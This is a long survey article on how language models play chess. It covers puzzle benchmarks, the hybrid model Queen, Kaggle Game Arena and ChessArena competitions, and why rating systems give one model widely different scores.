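| Model | One attempt | With the hint | Ten attempts | Ten attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-3B | 1.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 21.2% |
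| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.7% | 2.7% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| ChessGPT, base version | 27.9% | 30.5% | 58.7% | 33.8% |
| ChessGPT, chat version | 21.3% | 25.8% | 38.0% | 29.6% |

Feng and colleagues reported that the hint raised the base version of ChessGPT's score on checkmates in one move from 26.5% to 71.4%, but Ethan Tang later found almost no improvement. Harder puzzles don't fully explain the difference, because half of the 600 positions in Tang's test were also checkmates in one. Solving 71.4% of those would have given a score of about 36% even with every other answer wrong. The exact form of the prompt may explain the rest. The hint also reduced the share of legal moves from 76.3% to 66.3% for ChessGPT's chat version, and from 19.3% to 3.1% for RedPajama.

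ChessGPT did worse with feedback than with ten independent attempts. The base version scored 33.8% with feedback and 58.7% without it. Corrections that a person would find useful made the prompt less like the model's training data.

RedPajama rose to 21.2% without any chess training, nearly matching the chat version of ChessGPT. Ethan Tang draws a more positive conclusion from this, but the gain need not reflect any knowledge of chess, because feedback narrows the choice of moves considerably. A program that tried nine different moves at random from a list of 30 would find the only solution 30% of the time.

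The title's contrast between generalization and memorization is also too simple. The 13.3 million training puzzles excluded every test position, so KinGPT must have learned patterns that apply to new puzzles. Its success shows that a high puzzle score doesn't require reasoning in words, but it can't show whether C1-4B's written reasoning contributes to its answers.

### Queen: connecting a language model to Leela

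Queen, the model by Bhaskar and colleagues, gets its knowledge of the position from a chess network instead of learning everything from text. One half is BT5, a Leela network with 240 million parameters that plays at a near-superhuman level without search. The other is SmolLM3-3B, a general-purpose language model with little chess training. The FEN goes to Leela, which produces a list of numbers for each of the 64 squares at every layer. Between the language model's layers are 16 new blocks that give it access to those numbers:

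`x' = x + tanh(α) · attention(x, Leela's squares)`

Here x is the language model's activation for the current word. The attention term collects information from the squares relevant to that word, a process called cross-attention. The gate α starts at zero, so the new blocks change nothing at first, and training gradually opens the gate. The design comes from Flamingo, which connects a language model to an image network in a similar way.

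Bhaskar and colleagues also added a separate token for each square and each type of piece, because the ordinary tokenizer splits square names inconsistently and words such as "bishop" have meanings outside chess.

#### Learning to read the position

In the first phase of training, both networks stayed frozen. Only the new blocks and tokens changed, as the model learned to answer questions about positions from Lichess. A program generated the questions and checked the answers, and the four kinds came in this order:

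| Question | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Where pieces are now | List all pieces on the g-file | 99.97% |
| What pieces can do now | Which pieces can give check? | 98.97% |
| Where pieces will be | After a bishop moves to h4, list the pieces on the fourth rank | 99.97% |
| What pieces will be able to do | After a pawn moves to e4, what attacks or defends d5? | 96.07% |

Each question about a future position listed one to eight moves to follow. Hwang and colleagues' models had failed every time on a similar task, but they had to write out the whole FEN.

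#### Learning to explain and choose moves

The model could now describe a position but had never chosen a move or explained one. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,602 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol, which brought it to a rating of 1782. They then improved it through seven rounds of a loop that turns search into training data:

1. The model analyses a position and names three promising moves. If all three are mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
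2. The model separately analyses the position after each move.
3. If one of these analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position. The aim is to find positions that the model misjudges but whose consequences it understands.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, combines the three analyses into an explanation of the original position.
5. Stockfish compares the new main line with the model's original one at the point where they first differ. The explanation is kept only if its move is better.
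6. The model trains on the explanations that remain, between 150,000 and 285,000 per round.

The combined explanation must choose its move by a fixed rule:

`value of a position = highest value of −(opponent's value after the move)`

If the opponent's evaluations after the three moves are −2.25, +1.03 and +2.68 pawns, the first move is best, because it leaves the opponent worst off. Training on the result teaches the model to reach the same conclusion in one analysis instead of four. AlphaZero improved in a similar way, by learning to predict the results of its own search.

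Across eight measurements, the rating rose from 1782 to 2697, with one drop from 2539 to 2434. Each rating was based on only 32 games, so the drop could easily be chance. The final rating is close to the median grandmaster's 2730 and well above the frontier models' ratings in the same test. In puzzles, Queen's first move avoided a mistake 91.6% of the time, 9 percentage points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the frontier models. Its lead was only 2 points when the entire predicted line had to be free of mistakes.

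Queen plays without Stockfish or a search program, but its training depended on Stockfish to supply missing moves, filter the explanations and correct their numerical evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol was not essential to the training. A version that started from explanations built from engine calculations and fixed phrases was rated 2115 at first and 2497 after three rounds, when the original version was rated 2346.

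#### Removing parts of the system

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the early training without Leela and without the question curriculum. They tested these versions before the seven rounds of improvement.

| Version | Rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Without Leela | 514* | 9.7% |
| Without the curriculum | 514* | 1.3% |

The rating of 514 isn't a real measurement. C1-4B has the same starred rating in the main results, with a note that it lost all 32 games, and a player who loses every game has no finite Elo rating. The weakest opponent was rated 1978, so the test couldn't distinguish a beginner from a fair club player. The puzzle scores are more informative, and they show that both parts were necessary for a good start.

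A language model can learn more chess without Leela than these results show. The version without Leela scored 9.7% on the puzzles, even though it received a complete list of the pieces. C1-4B, which is about the same size and also has no chess network, scored 43.2% on the same puzzles, so the training method evidently matters too.

#### Strong moves, weaker explanations

GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations from 1 to 5, using Stockfish's best lines as a reference. Structural coherence concerns the moves and variations in an explanation, and conceptual coherence concerns whether it uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly. All five models wrote fluent English, scoring from 4.45 (Queen) to 4.99 (GPT-5.6 Sol) for fluency.

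| Model | Structural coherence | Conceptual coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 |
| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 |

Queen scored below GPT-5.6 Luna on concepts despite playing far better. GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own writing, but that wouldn't explain this result. A likely reason is that Stockfish can reject bad moves in the training loop but can't detect when a sentence wrongly calls something a fork, so such errors can pass from one round to the next.

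### Whether this is a language model playing chess

Like a reasoning model, Queen writes out an analysis before giving its move as text. Its rating rose by 915 points while Leela apparently stayed the same, so the language model and the connecting blocks must have learned to use Leela's information much better.

However, Leela could already play better than Queen does, so Queen might have learned only to read Leela's preferred move and add a plausible explanation. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this in 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, and Queen's move differed from Leela's in 53.8% of them. This is weak evidence against copying, because even a slightly inaccurate copy would often choose a different move when several are almost equally good.

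Queen is better described as a hybrid, because it receives the position from a network built for chess. Its rating is therefore weak evidence of how well language models can learn chess from text. C1-4B and ChessLLM are better evidence.

It is also unclear whether Queen's written analysis affects its choice of move. Queen writes the analysis before giving the move, but it has Leela's information from the first word, so it could select a move before writing anything. Researchers could test this by altering the analysis partway through and checking whether the move changes. Bhaskar and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

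## Competitions between language models

In a competition, language models play each other instead of an engine. The test gets harder as the entrants improve, and it has no list of correct answers that could leak into training data. Google gave this as one reason for launching Kaggle Game Arena in August 2025.

Competitions between language models show only the models' relative strength. Two programs that move at random would each score about 50% against the other, and so would two equally strong grandmasters. A model's share of the points can also fall when better models join, even if its own play hasn't changed.

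In early attempts, the models couldn't finish a game. Kolasani and colleagues first planned to match language models against each other in their *LLM Chess* test, but no game reached an end, even with longer prompts, so they made the opponent a player that moves at random. Topsakal's *Evaluating Large Language Models with Grid-Based Game Competitions* (July 2024) had models compete at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Gomoku rather than chess, with open code and a public leaderboard.

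### The rules of Kaggle Game Arena

Google DeepMind runs Game Arena with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions. Chess was Game Arena's first game, and poker and the party game Werewolf followed in February 2026.

On each turn the prompt gives the position in FEN, the moves so far and the model's colour, with instructions to play the strongest legal move, reason step by step, and finish with "Final Answer:" and a move in SAN. The models can't use tools, including chess engines, and they get no list of legal moves.

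Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that the prompt includes the words "your strongest move" because a model might otherwise reasonably assume that the user wants a friendly game. They add that it contains both the FEN and the game record because some early entrants read FEN poorly but could follow the moves.

After an illegal or unreadable move, the harness tells the model only that the move was not legal and asks for another. A model gets three retries per turn and loses the game if the fourth attempt also fails. If each attempt failed independently with probability p, the chance of a forfeit on any turn would be:

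`P(forfeit) = p^4`

A model with a 10% error rate would then forfeit only about one 40-move game in 250. So if a model forfeits often under these rules, either its error rate is very high or it keeps misreading the board after misreading it once.

The harness accepts a move without its "+" or "#". If a move is ambiguous, such as `Ne2` when two knights can reach e2, the harness picks one of the possible moves at random. This saves the model from an error but may move the wrong piece.

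Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, a guide for people who add games to the platform, advises against listing legal moves because a model might pick from the list mechanically instead of studying the position. It also describes a serious fault in some earlier harnesses. When they found no properly formatted answer, they searched the model's explanation for any legal move and played it, often choosing one the model had considered and rejected. In the archive of one unnamed game, this happened 7,477 times and affected 74% of the matches. The guide tells developers to ask the model again instead.

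### The exhibition of August 2025

Game Arena opened with a knockout tournament on 5–7 August 2025. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), a preview on Chess.com, lists the eight entrants:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from Google
- o3 and o4-mini, from OpenAI
- Claude 4 Opus, from Anthropic
- Grok 4, from xAI
- DeepSeek R1, from DeepSeek
- Kimi K2, from Moonshot AI

Preliminary matches determined the seeding. Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament* describes a format in which a match had up to four games and a model needed 2.5 points to advance. Some matches ended with scores such as 4–0, so play could continue after a match was decided.

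OpenAI's o3 won the Kaggle Game Arena chess exhibition, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and Grok 4 by 4–0 each, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Kimi K2 lost because it made illegal moves, so that match showed little about how well o3 played. Gemini 2.5 Pro took third place by beating o4-mini 3.5–0.5.

Most games in the exhibition ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, as The Spectator noted, but illegal moves remained a major problem for some models. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla et al., 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in the Game Arena chess competition to illegal moves.

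Lou and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program to check its own moves. Whenever a move was illegal or the code failed to run, the model received the error and revised the program. Chess took 64 rounds of revision, one of the highest counts among the 145 games they tried, but afterwards every move in the test runs was legal. Given enough feedback, the model could therefore write down the rules of chess correctly, although it often broke them when it played.

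### A game from the final

The game that The Spectator reprinted from the final shows sound opening play followed by serious mistakes on both sides. With o3 as White, the first ten moves by each side follow a main line of the Najdorf, a heavily analysed branch of the Sicilian Defence. After these moves, o3 has castled queenside and has its queen on f3, while Grok 4's king is still on e8. In FEN, the pieces stand as follows:

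`r1b1k2r/2qnbppp/p2ppn2/1p4B1/3NPPP1/2N2Q2/PPP4P/2KR1B1R`

Then the play got much worse.

| Move | What happened |
|---|---|
| `11. e5` | o3 attacks a knight with its pawn but opens the long diagonal towards its own queen on f3. |
| `11... Bb7` | Grok 4 attacks the queen, which can't move away without exposing the rook on h1. |
| `12. Bg2` | o3 protects the rook but leaves the queen to be taken. |
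| `12... Bxf3 13. Bxf3` | Grok 4 wins a queen for a bishop. |
| `16. exd6+` | After some exchanges, o3's pawn attacks Black's king and queen. |
| `16... Qxd6` | Grok 4 takes the pawn with its queen instead of its king. |
| `17. Nf5+ Ke6 18. Nxd6` | o3's knight attacks the king and queen together and wins the queen. |

Black recaptured the knight, which left each side with two rooks, one minor piece and six pawns. By move 22 White was a pawn ahead, and Grok 4 resigned on move 54.

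Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues print a sample game from Game Arena that follows a standard opening exactly for the first nine moves by each side. The models could have played these moves from memory. A competition as a whole has no fixed answers, but every ordinary game starts from the same position, which the models have seen many times.

Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said of the final, "Grok made so many mistakes in these games, but OpenAI did not", according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. This is too generous to o3 in at least the game above, where it gave away its queen first. A stronger opponent would have won from there. Grok 4 had looked like the favourite until the last day. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said before the final that the company had spent "almost no effort on chess".

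### How strong the finalists were

Estimates of the finalists' strength varied widely. Particle.news' *OpenAI’s o3 Sweeps Grok 4 to Win Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition* reports that Magnus Carlsen put o3 near 1200 and Grok 4 around 800, while analysts placed Grok 4 between 1600 and 1800. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) reports that the first full ranking included estimated human-equivalent ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

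A four-game match can't settle such disagreements. By the Elo formula, the 291-point gap in the ranking gives o3 an expected score of 84% per game. If there were no draws, o3 would win all four games about half the time. With the 400-point gap Carlsen estimated, it would do so about two-thirds of the time, so the 4–0 result is unsurprising on either estimate. The result also doesn't show how strong either player is, because the formula uses only the difference between their ratings.

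### The all-play-all leaderboard

The exhibition did not determine Game Arena's ranking. For that, Kaggle had every model play every other, mostly without an audience. Google had promised more than a hundred games between each pair of models, but according to Chessdom the first ranking used "40+". The later ranking used exactly 40, with each model playing White in half of them.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculate the ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the Elo formula but fits all the ratings at once.

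The program estimates the ratings that best fit all the results, counting each draw as half a win and fixing the lowest rating at 0.

Eleven models competed in February 2026, making 55 pairs and 2,200 games. In a second version of the test, games start from 20 popular openings, after each side has made one move. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues added this version after noticing that the models always preferred the Sicilian Defence.

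| Model | Rating, normal start | 95% interval | Rating, varied openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | 252 |
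| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | 228 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | fixed | 0 |

The two Gemini models were clearly ahead of the rest but too close to rank against each other, and they swapped places when the games used varied openings. The order of the other models stayed the same, so the ranking doesn't depend on how well each model knows particular openings, such as the Sicilian.

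The field became much stronger in six months. In August 2025, o3 won every game of the exhibition, but by these ratings it would score only about 14% against Gemini 3 Pro.

The largest rating gaps are uncertain. A difference of 1,325 points predicts that DeepSeek V3.2 would take about one point from Gemini 3 Pro in 2,000 games. Forty games between them are too few to measure a gap that large, so the estimate depends mostly on results involving the models rated between them. Forty games are more than enough to show which model is stronger in a one-sided pair, but too few in a close one, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues want a scheduler that gives more games to close pairs.

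All the models ran at their providers' default settings, which don't necessarily allow the most reasoning. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 ranked below the older o3, although the two models' intervals also overlap.

#### Where the games were decided

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each side's winning chances throughout the games. The chances were about equal in the opening and diverged in the middlegame, where memorized moves run out.

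Illegal moves showed a similar pattern. The best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average after illegal moves, and GPT-5.2 usually needed fewer than one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of them came in the first half of the game. One frequent error was leaving the king in check.

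Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, probably because those opponents create more checks and pins, which leave fewer legal moves. A model's illegal-move rate in a competition therefore depends partly on its opponents.

#### Later standings and the host's own models

According to Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranked first in the standings of 6 April 2026, with a rating of about 1415 against 1314 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That 101-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 64% against the other. GPT-5.6 Sol and later models came out too late to be included.

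Google DeepMind runs a contest that its own models lead. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, calls the platform independent, but Kelly is a product manager at Google DeepMind. Kelly also reports that the Gemini models' written reasoning uses ideas such as pawn structure and king safety, but this doesn't show that those ideas determined the moves.

The harness, prompts and evaluation scripts are public, along with the complete games and, where available, the models' explanations. Anyone can replay a disputed game, look for moves that the harness misread, or recalculate the ratings. But the published games don't show whether a developer trained a model on chess or on this particular prompt.

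The results show little sign of favouritism towards Google's models. OpenAI's o3 won the exhibition, and Gemini 3 Pro lost money in Game Arena's poker contest. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest rating of the three frontier models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested against engines, in a study that used a different prompt and had no connection to Game Arena.

### ChessArena

Researchers at Nanjing University, Baidu and another Chinese university ran a separate competition, *ChessArena*, and presented it at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. It covered 13 language models and more than 800 games, with four modes of play. Three take their names from fast and normal chess, but the difference lies in how much the model may write, not in a clock:

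- In Bullet, the model sees the position and must give a move without any reasoning.
- In Blitz, a model that isn't a reasoning model may write some analysis first.
- In Standard, a reasoning model works through the position before it answers.
- In Blindfold, the model gets only the earlier moves, as a conversation, and has to work out the position.

The ratings use the Glicko system, which gives each player a rating and a deviation that measures how uncertain it is. New players start at 1500 with a deviation of 350, and the deviation shrinks as they play. The likely range is:

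`95% interval ≈ rating ± 1.96 × deviation`

o3 had a rating of 1948 with a deviation of 78, which gives a range of roughly 1795 to 2101. The organisers paired players with similar, well-established ratings because those games reduce the uncertainty fastest. A new model needed about 30 games for a usable rating.

Each combination of model, mode and input counted as a separate player. The table shows some of these players, with and without a list of legal moves in the prompt.

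| Player | Mode | With legal moves | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | – | – | 2220 |
| o3 | Standard | – | 1948 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Standard | 1830 | 1743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Standard | 1819 | 1616 |
| GPT-4.1 | Blindfold | 1699 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Blitz | 1686 | 1623 |
| GPT-4.1 | Bullet | 1583 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Blitz | 1553 | 1482 |
| Random mover | – | 1524 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Blitz | 1335 | – |

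No language model beat Maia-1100, an engine that imitates amateur players and has a rating of about 1600 on Lichess. Some models finished below a player that chose legal moves at random, mainly because they forfeited games by making illegal moves or giving unreadable answers. The random player's rating of 1524 shows how little the competition's ratings resemble those of human players.

Blindfold mode affected models very differently. In a separate test of single moves without a legal-move list, DeepSeek-R1 gave a legal move 82.5% of the time in Standard mode but 44.6% in Blindfold. o3's share fell from 98.0% to 86.9%. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 72% in Blitz and Blindfold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 68.4% to 77.3%.

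*ChessArena* reports that DeepSeek-R1 tried to reconstruct the whole board and had trouble in long games, while GPT-4.1 mostly seemed to guess a continuation from the last move. These guesses were often legal but rarely strong. Completion models continue a game record in a similar way, and their natural input is a list of moves rather than a FEN.

The competition also produced training data. The organisers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general writing about chess and on selected games from the arena, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards from Stockfish. With the legal moves supplied, its Blitz rating rose from 1335 to 1776, higher than that of any other non-reasoning model, but it still played poorly without them.

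ChessArena tested models from the generation of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its main finding no longer holds for the best models. In the October 2026 tests by Bhaskar and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were rated about 470 and 600 points above Maia-1100 on the Lichess scale. Even allowing for wide margins of error, both models would be strong favourites against it.

### Open arenas

Several smaller projects run ongoing competitions that models can join. *TextArena* (2025) offers dozens of text-based games, including chess, in which models can play each other or people. Its leaderboard uses TrueSkill, which, like Glicko, tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) describes Board Game Bench, which has language models compete at board games and ranks them by wins and losses.

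ChessBenchLLM publishes more detailed rules. Each model receives the position in FEN, a drawing of the board, the game so far and its own earlier reasoning, and answers in UCI notation. It gets one retry after an illegal move, two fewer than in Game Arena, and forfeits after a second illegal move.

ChessBenchLLM also includes engines of known strength among the opponents. If two language models play equally badly, their games against each other will be close, but both will lose to the engines and receive low ratings.

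## Why one model receives very different ratings

In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro received chess ratings more than a thousand points apart. The leaderboard described in *ChessBench* gave it 1149, the level of a casual player. Doroshenko reports 1415 from Kaggle Game Arena on 6 April, and Doroshenko's digest of 26 April gives 1869 from the reasoning table of the AI Chess Leaderboard. In October, Bhaskar and colleagues reported 2201. If all four ratings were on one scale, the Elo formula would predict that the 2201 version would score 99.8% of the points against the 1149 version.

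The table lists the test conditions for each rating. It also includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's two November ratings from ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a test with unusually full documentation.

| | ChessBench | Kaggle Game Arena | AI Chess Leaderboard | Bhaskar and colleagues | ChessBenchLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1149 | 1415 | 1869 | 2201 | 2178; 2037 |
| Date in 2026 | 28 July | 6 April | 26 April | October | November |
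| Opponents | not stated | other language models | not stated | eight engines | engines and language models |
| Input | not stated | FEN, moves so far | not stated | current and earlier FENs | FEN, board drawing, moves so far |
| Legal moves listed | not stated | no | not stated | no | no |
| After an illegal move | forfeit; retries not stated | three retries, then forfeit | not stated | not stated | one retry, then forfeit |
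| Reasoning effort | not stated | provider's default | not stated | high | high; medium |
| Games | not stated | 40 per opponent | not stated | 32 | 18; 60 |

The Kaggle conditions are those of the February ranking. The *ChessBench* commentary and Doroshenko's digests give scores but hardly any details of the test conditions, so 1149 and 1869 are the hardest scores to interpret.

### Where the scale starts

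Kaggle sets its weakest model to 0, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating of 1415 puts it 1,415 points above that model. Comparing this with human ratings requires a player rated on both scales. OpenAI's o3 had 1009 in Kaggle's February ranking and an estimated human rating of 1686 in Chessdom's report of August 2025, a difference of 677 points. Adding that difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating gives about 2090. But Magnus Carlsen had put o3 near 1200, and using his figure instead gives about 1600.

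Rating systems have different starting points, so a program that plays random legal moves can receive very different ratings. Kolasani and colleagues measured its rating as −122 on the Chess.com scale, from 1,000 games against each of Komodo Dragon's first four levels. ChessBenchLLM assigns it 400, because Lichess ratings go no lower. In the ChessArena competition, it finished at 1524.

This difference may explain another disagreement about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doroshenko reported a rating of 1511 on the LLM Chess leaderboard in May 2026, which is 526 points below ChessBenchLLM's figure for medium effort. However, the model is about 1,633 points above the random mover on LLM Chess and 1,637 points above it on ChessBenchLLM. The close match is partly luck, because ChessBenchLLM chose the random mover's rating of 400 instead of measuring it.

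Engines make better anchors than a random mover, but their names can be misleading. Maia-2200 imitates players rated 2200, yet Bhaskar and colleagues anchor it at 2037. An engine that searches also needs a fixed limit on its search. Bhaskar and colleagues limit the number of positions Stockfish examines, and its rating ranges from 1978 with 10 positions to 2838 with 3,000. ChessBenchLLM instead gives its strongest anchor, the engine Eubos, 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move, so Eubos's strength depends partly on the computer it runs on.

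Converting between human rating scales can also widen or narrow the gaps between ratings. ChessBenchLLM estimates FIDE ratings from survey data and puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 2040 for high effort and 1825 for medium. The gap is about 215 points on the FIDE scale but 141 on the Lichess scale.

### Gaps that a different zero can't explain

If the tests differed only in their starting points, the gap between any two models would be the same in all of them.

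| Gemini 3.1 Pro compared with | Test | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | ChessBench | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | LLM Chess leaderboard | −21 |
| GPT-5.5 | ChessBenchLLM, both at medium effort | 1,573 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Bhaskar and colleagues, both at high effort | 130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChessBenchLLM, both at high effort | 591 |

Chance can't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,573-point lead over GPT-5.5 on ChessBenchLLM, where their 95% intervals are 1923 to 2152 and 348 to 580. At high effort, GPT-5.5 was rated even lower, at 378, which is below the random mover. Something in this harness evidently lowers GPT-5.5's rating, though the site doesn't identify the cause. Illegal moves don't fully explain it. At medium effort, 97.6% of GPT-5.5's first attempts were legal, so with one retry it would forfeit only about 2% of 40-move games, unless it tends to repeat its errors.

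### What a forfeit costs

In ChessBenchLLM, 99.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first attempts at medium effort were legal. Its ChessBench coherence score also implies an error rate of about 0.5% per move. If errors are independent, a model with that error rate would forfeit about 18% of 40-move games in a harness that allows no retries, but only about 0.1% in one that allows a single retry per move.

The effect on the rating depends on the opponent. If a model forfeits a share f of its games and would otherwise score E, then:

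`actual score = (1 − f) × E`

The table shows the result for f = 18%.

| Opponent | Score without forfeits | Score with forfeits | Rating points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points stronger | 9% | 7% | 38 |
| Equal | 50% | 41% | 63 |
| 200 points weaker | 76% | 62% | 113 |
| 400 points weaker | 91% | 75% | 213 |

Forfeits lower a model's rating most against weak opponents, because it loses games that it would have won. They also limit how high the rating can go. Even a perfect player who forfeits 18% of games scores at most 82%, which corresponds to a rating 263 points above the opposition. Against opponents rated 900, such a player could not exceed about 1160. This could explain ChessBench's rating of 1149 if its opponents were that weak. Against opponents as strong as the model, forfeits would explain only about 60 of the 1,052 points between 1149 and 2201.

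### What the model receives

Kolasani and colleagues measured how a change of prompt affected models' scores, which can be converted into rating points. When the board and the legal moves were in the prompt instead of available on request, o4-mini's score against the random mover rose from 73.3% to 96.7%, equivalent to about 410 points. Grok 3 Mini's rose from 61.7% to 71.7%, or about 80 points. These values are rough because each score comes from 30 games. One more loss with the fuller prompt would have cut o4-mini's gain to about 280 points.

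How much a piece of information helps also depends on what else is in the prompt. Adding the earlier moves to the standard test improved the scores of both Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini. When the prompt already included the board and legal moves, adding the earlier moves lowered Grok 3 Mini's score from 71.7% to 66.7% and o4-mini's from 96.7% to 95.0%. These drops could be chance, but they don't support a fixed correction, such as subtracting 50 points from every model that sees the game history.

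### Reasoning effort and time limits

ChessBenchLLM rates each effort setting as a separate player.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 649 | 1866 | 1755 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | 623 | 1963 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | – | 2037 | 2178 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1225 | 1507 | 1587 | 1495 |
| GPT-5.5 | 523 | 464 | 378 | 501 |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 1,340 points between medium and high effort, more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the four ratings for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 gained nothing from any setting above low. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 141 points between medium and high, with widely overlapping intervals. It could be much weaker below medium, so if ChessBench used a low setting without reporting it, that might account for a large part of ChessBench's lower figure.

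The same effort label can also mean different things for different models. A game at medium effort cost an average of $0.26 with Gemini 3 Pro and $1.13 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that the newer model wrote far more before each move.

More reasoning takes longer, so a model can lose games by exceeding a time limit. Kolasani and colleagues counted timeouts as losses against Dragon but left them out of the results against the random mover. They attribute the lower ranking of some OpenAI models at higher effort to timeouts, and a longer limit did not solve the problem. A timeout affects the rating in the same way as a forfeit for an illegal move, so it also lowers the rating most when the opponent is weak.

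### The estimate and its margin of error

Kolasani and colleagues look for the rating R that makes the observed results most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. With S as the result of a game (1, 0.5 or 0) and E as the score the Elo formula predicts, R maximises:

`log-likelihood = Σ [S · ln E + (1 − S) · ln(1 − E)]`

The slope of this curve is proportional to `Σ (S − E)`, so it peaks where the predicted total equals the points scored. Kolasani and colleagues then add 35 rating points because their models always play Black.

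The sharper the peak of the curve, the more precise the estimate. Its curvature gives the standard error:

`SE = 1 / √( Σ E(1 − E) · (ln 10 / 400)² )`

In an evenly matched game, the expected score E is 0.5, so E(1 − E) is 0.25, which sums to 8 over 32 such games. The constant ln 10 / 400 is about 0.00576, so the standard error of the rating is 1 / (√8 × 0.00576), or about 61 points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±120 points (1.96 standard errors). Narrowing it to ±50 would take about 185 games.

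A game between unevenly matched players provides less information about their ratings, because its result is easier to predict. With a gap of 400 points, E(1 − E) falls to 0.083, a third of its value in an even game. Gemini 3.1 Pro played 32 games against engines rated from 1978 to 2865, including many games it was almost certain to lose. At a rating of 2201, E(1 − E) summed over all 32 games is only 3.8, about the same as for 15 even games. The interval is therefore about ±175 points, from roughly 2025 to 2375, which contains both of ChessBenchLLM's ratings.

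The formula measures only the chance variation in the results. It assumes that the anchors' ratings are exact and that the games are independent, which they would not be if an engine kept repeating the same game. Kolasani and colleagues checked for repetition by playing 1,000 games between Dragon's two lowest levels, and found that game length and the material left on the board varied considerably.

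### When a player loses every game

For a player with no points, the likelihood keeps rising as the rating R falls, so there is no finite estimate. The results can still rule out high ratings. The chess-trained model C1-4B lost all 32 of its games in the test by Bhaskar and colleagues, and a player rated 1800 would do the same only about 5% of the time, assuming no draws. C1-4B's listed rating of 514 is only a placeholder, but its true rating is probably below 1800 on that scale.

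Testers differ in how they rate a model that has won or lost every game. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* leaves its rating blank. Glicko systems always produce a number, because they start each player at an assumed rating and adjust it after the games. On Chess Arena, an open server unrelated to the ChessArena competition, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 1779 ± 242 after winning its first two games. The site describes its scale as "arbitrary, not Elo-equivalent".

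When a player has few games, its Glicko rating may depend mostly on its assumed starting rating. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort had a ChessBenchLLM rating of 2101 after a single game, which it lost. Under the site's rules, new players start at 1500, and a loss can't raise a rating, so the program must have given this model a higher starting rating.

ChessBenchLLM also states that it has no rating floor, so very weak models can be rated below the random mover. But in November, three models were rated exactly −500 despite winning 5%, 10% and 12% of their games. There seems to be a floor in practice, which would hide any difference between these models.

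### From engines to people

ChessBenchLLM's creator expects language models to do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. A person can study a model's earlier games, which an engine set to a fixed strength doesn't do. The model doesn't learn from one game to the next unless its developer retrains it, so a trap that worked once may keep working. One such trap is Acher's four-move sequence, which drew illegal moves from several OpenAI models.

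DeepMind's searchless chess network is evidence to the contrary, as it was rated higher against people (2895) than against bots (2299). But its human opponents on Lichess were playing blitz, so they had little time to look for a recurring fault, and the network could choose only legal moves.

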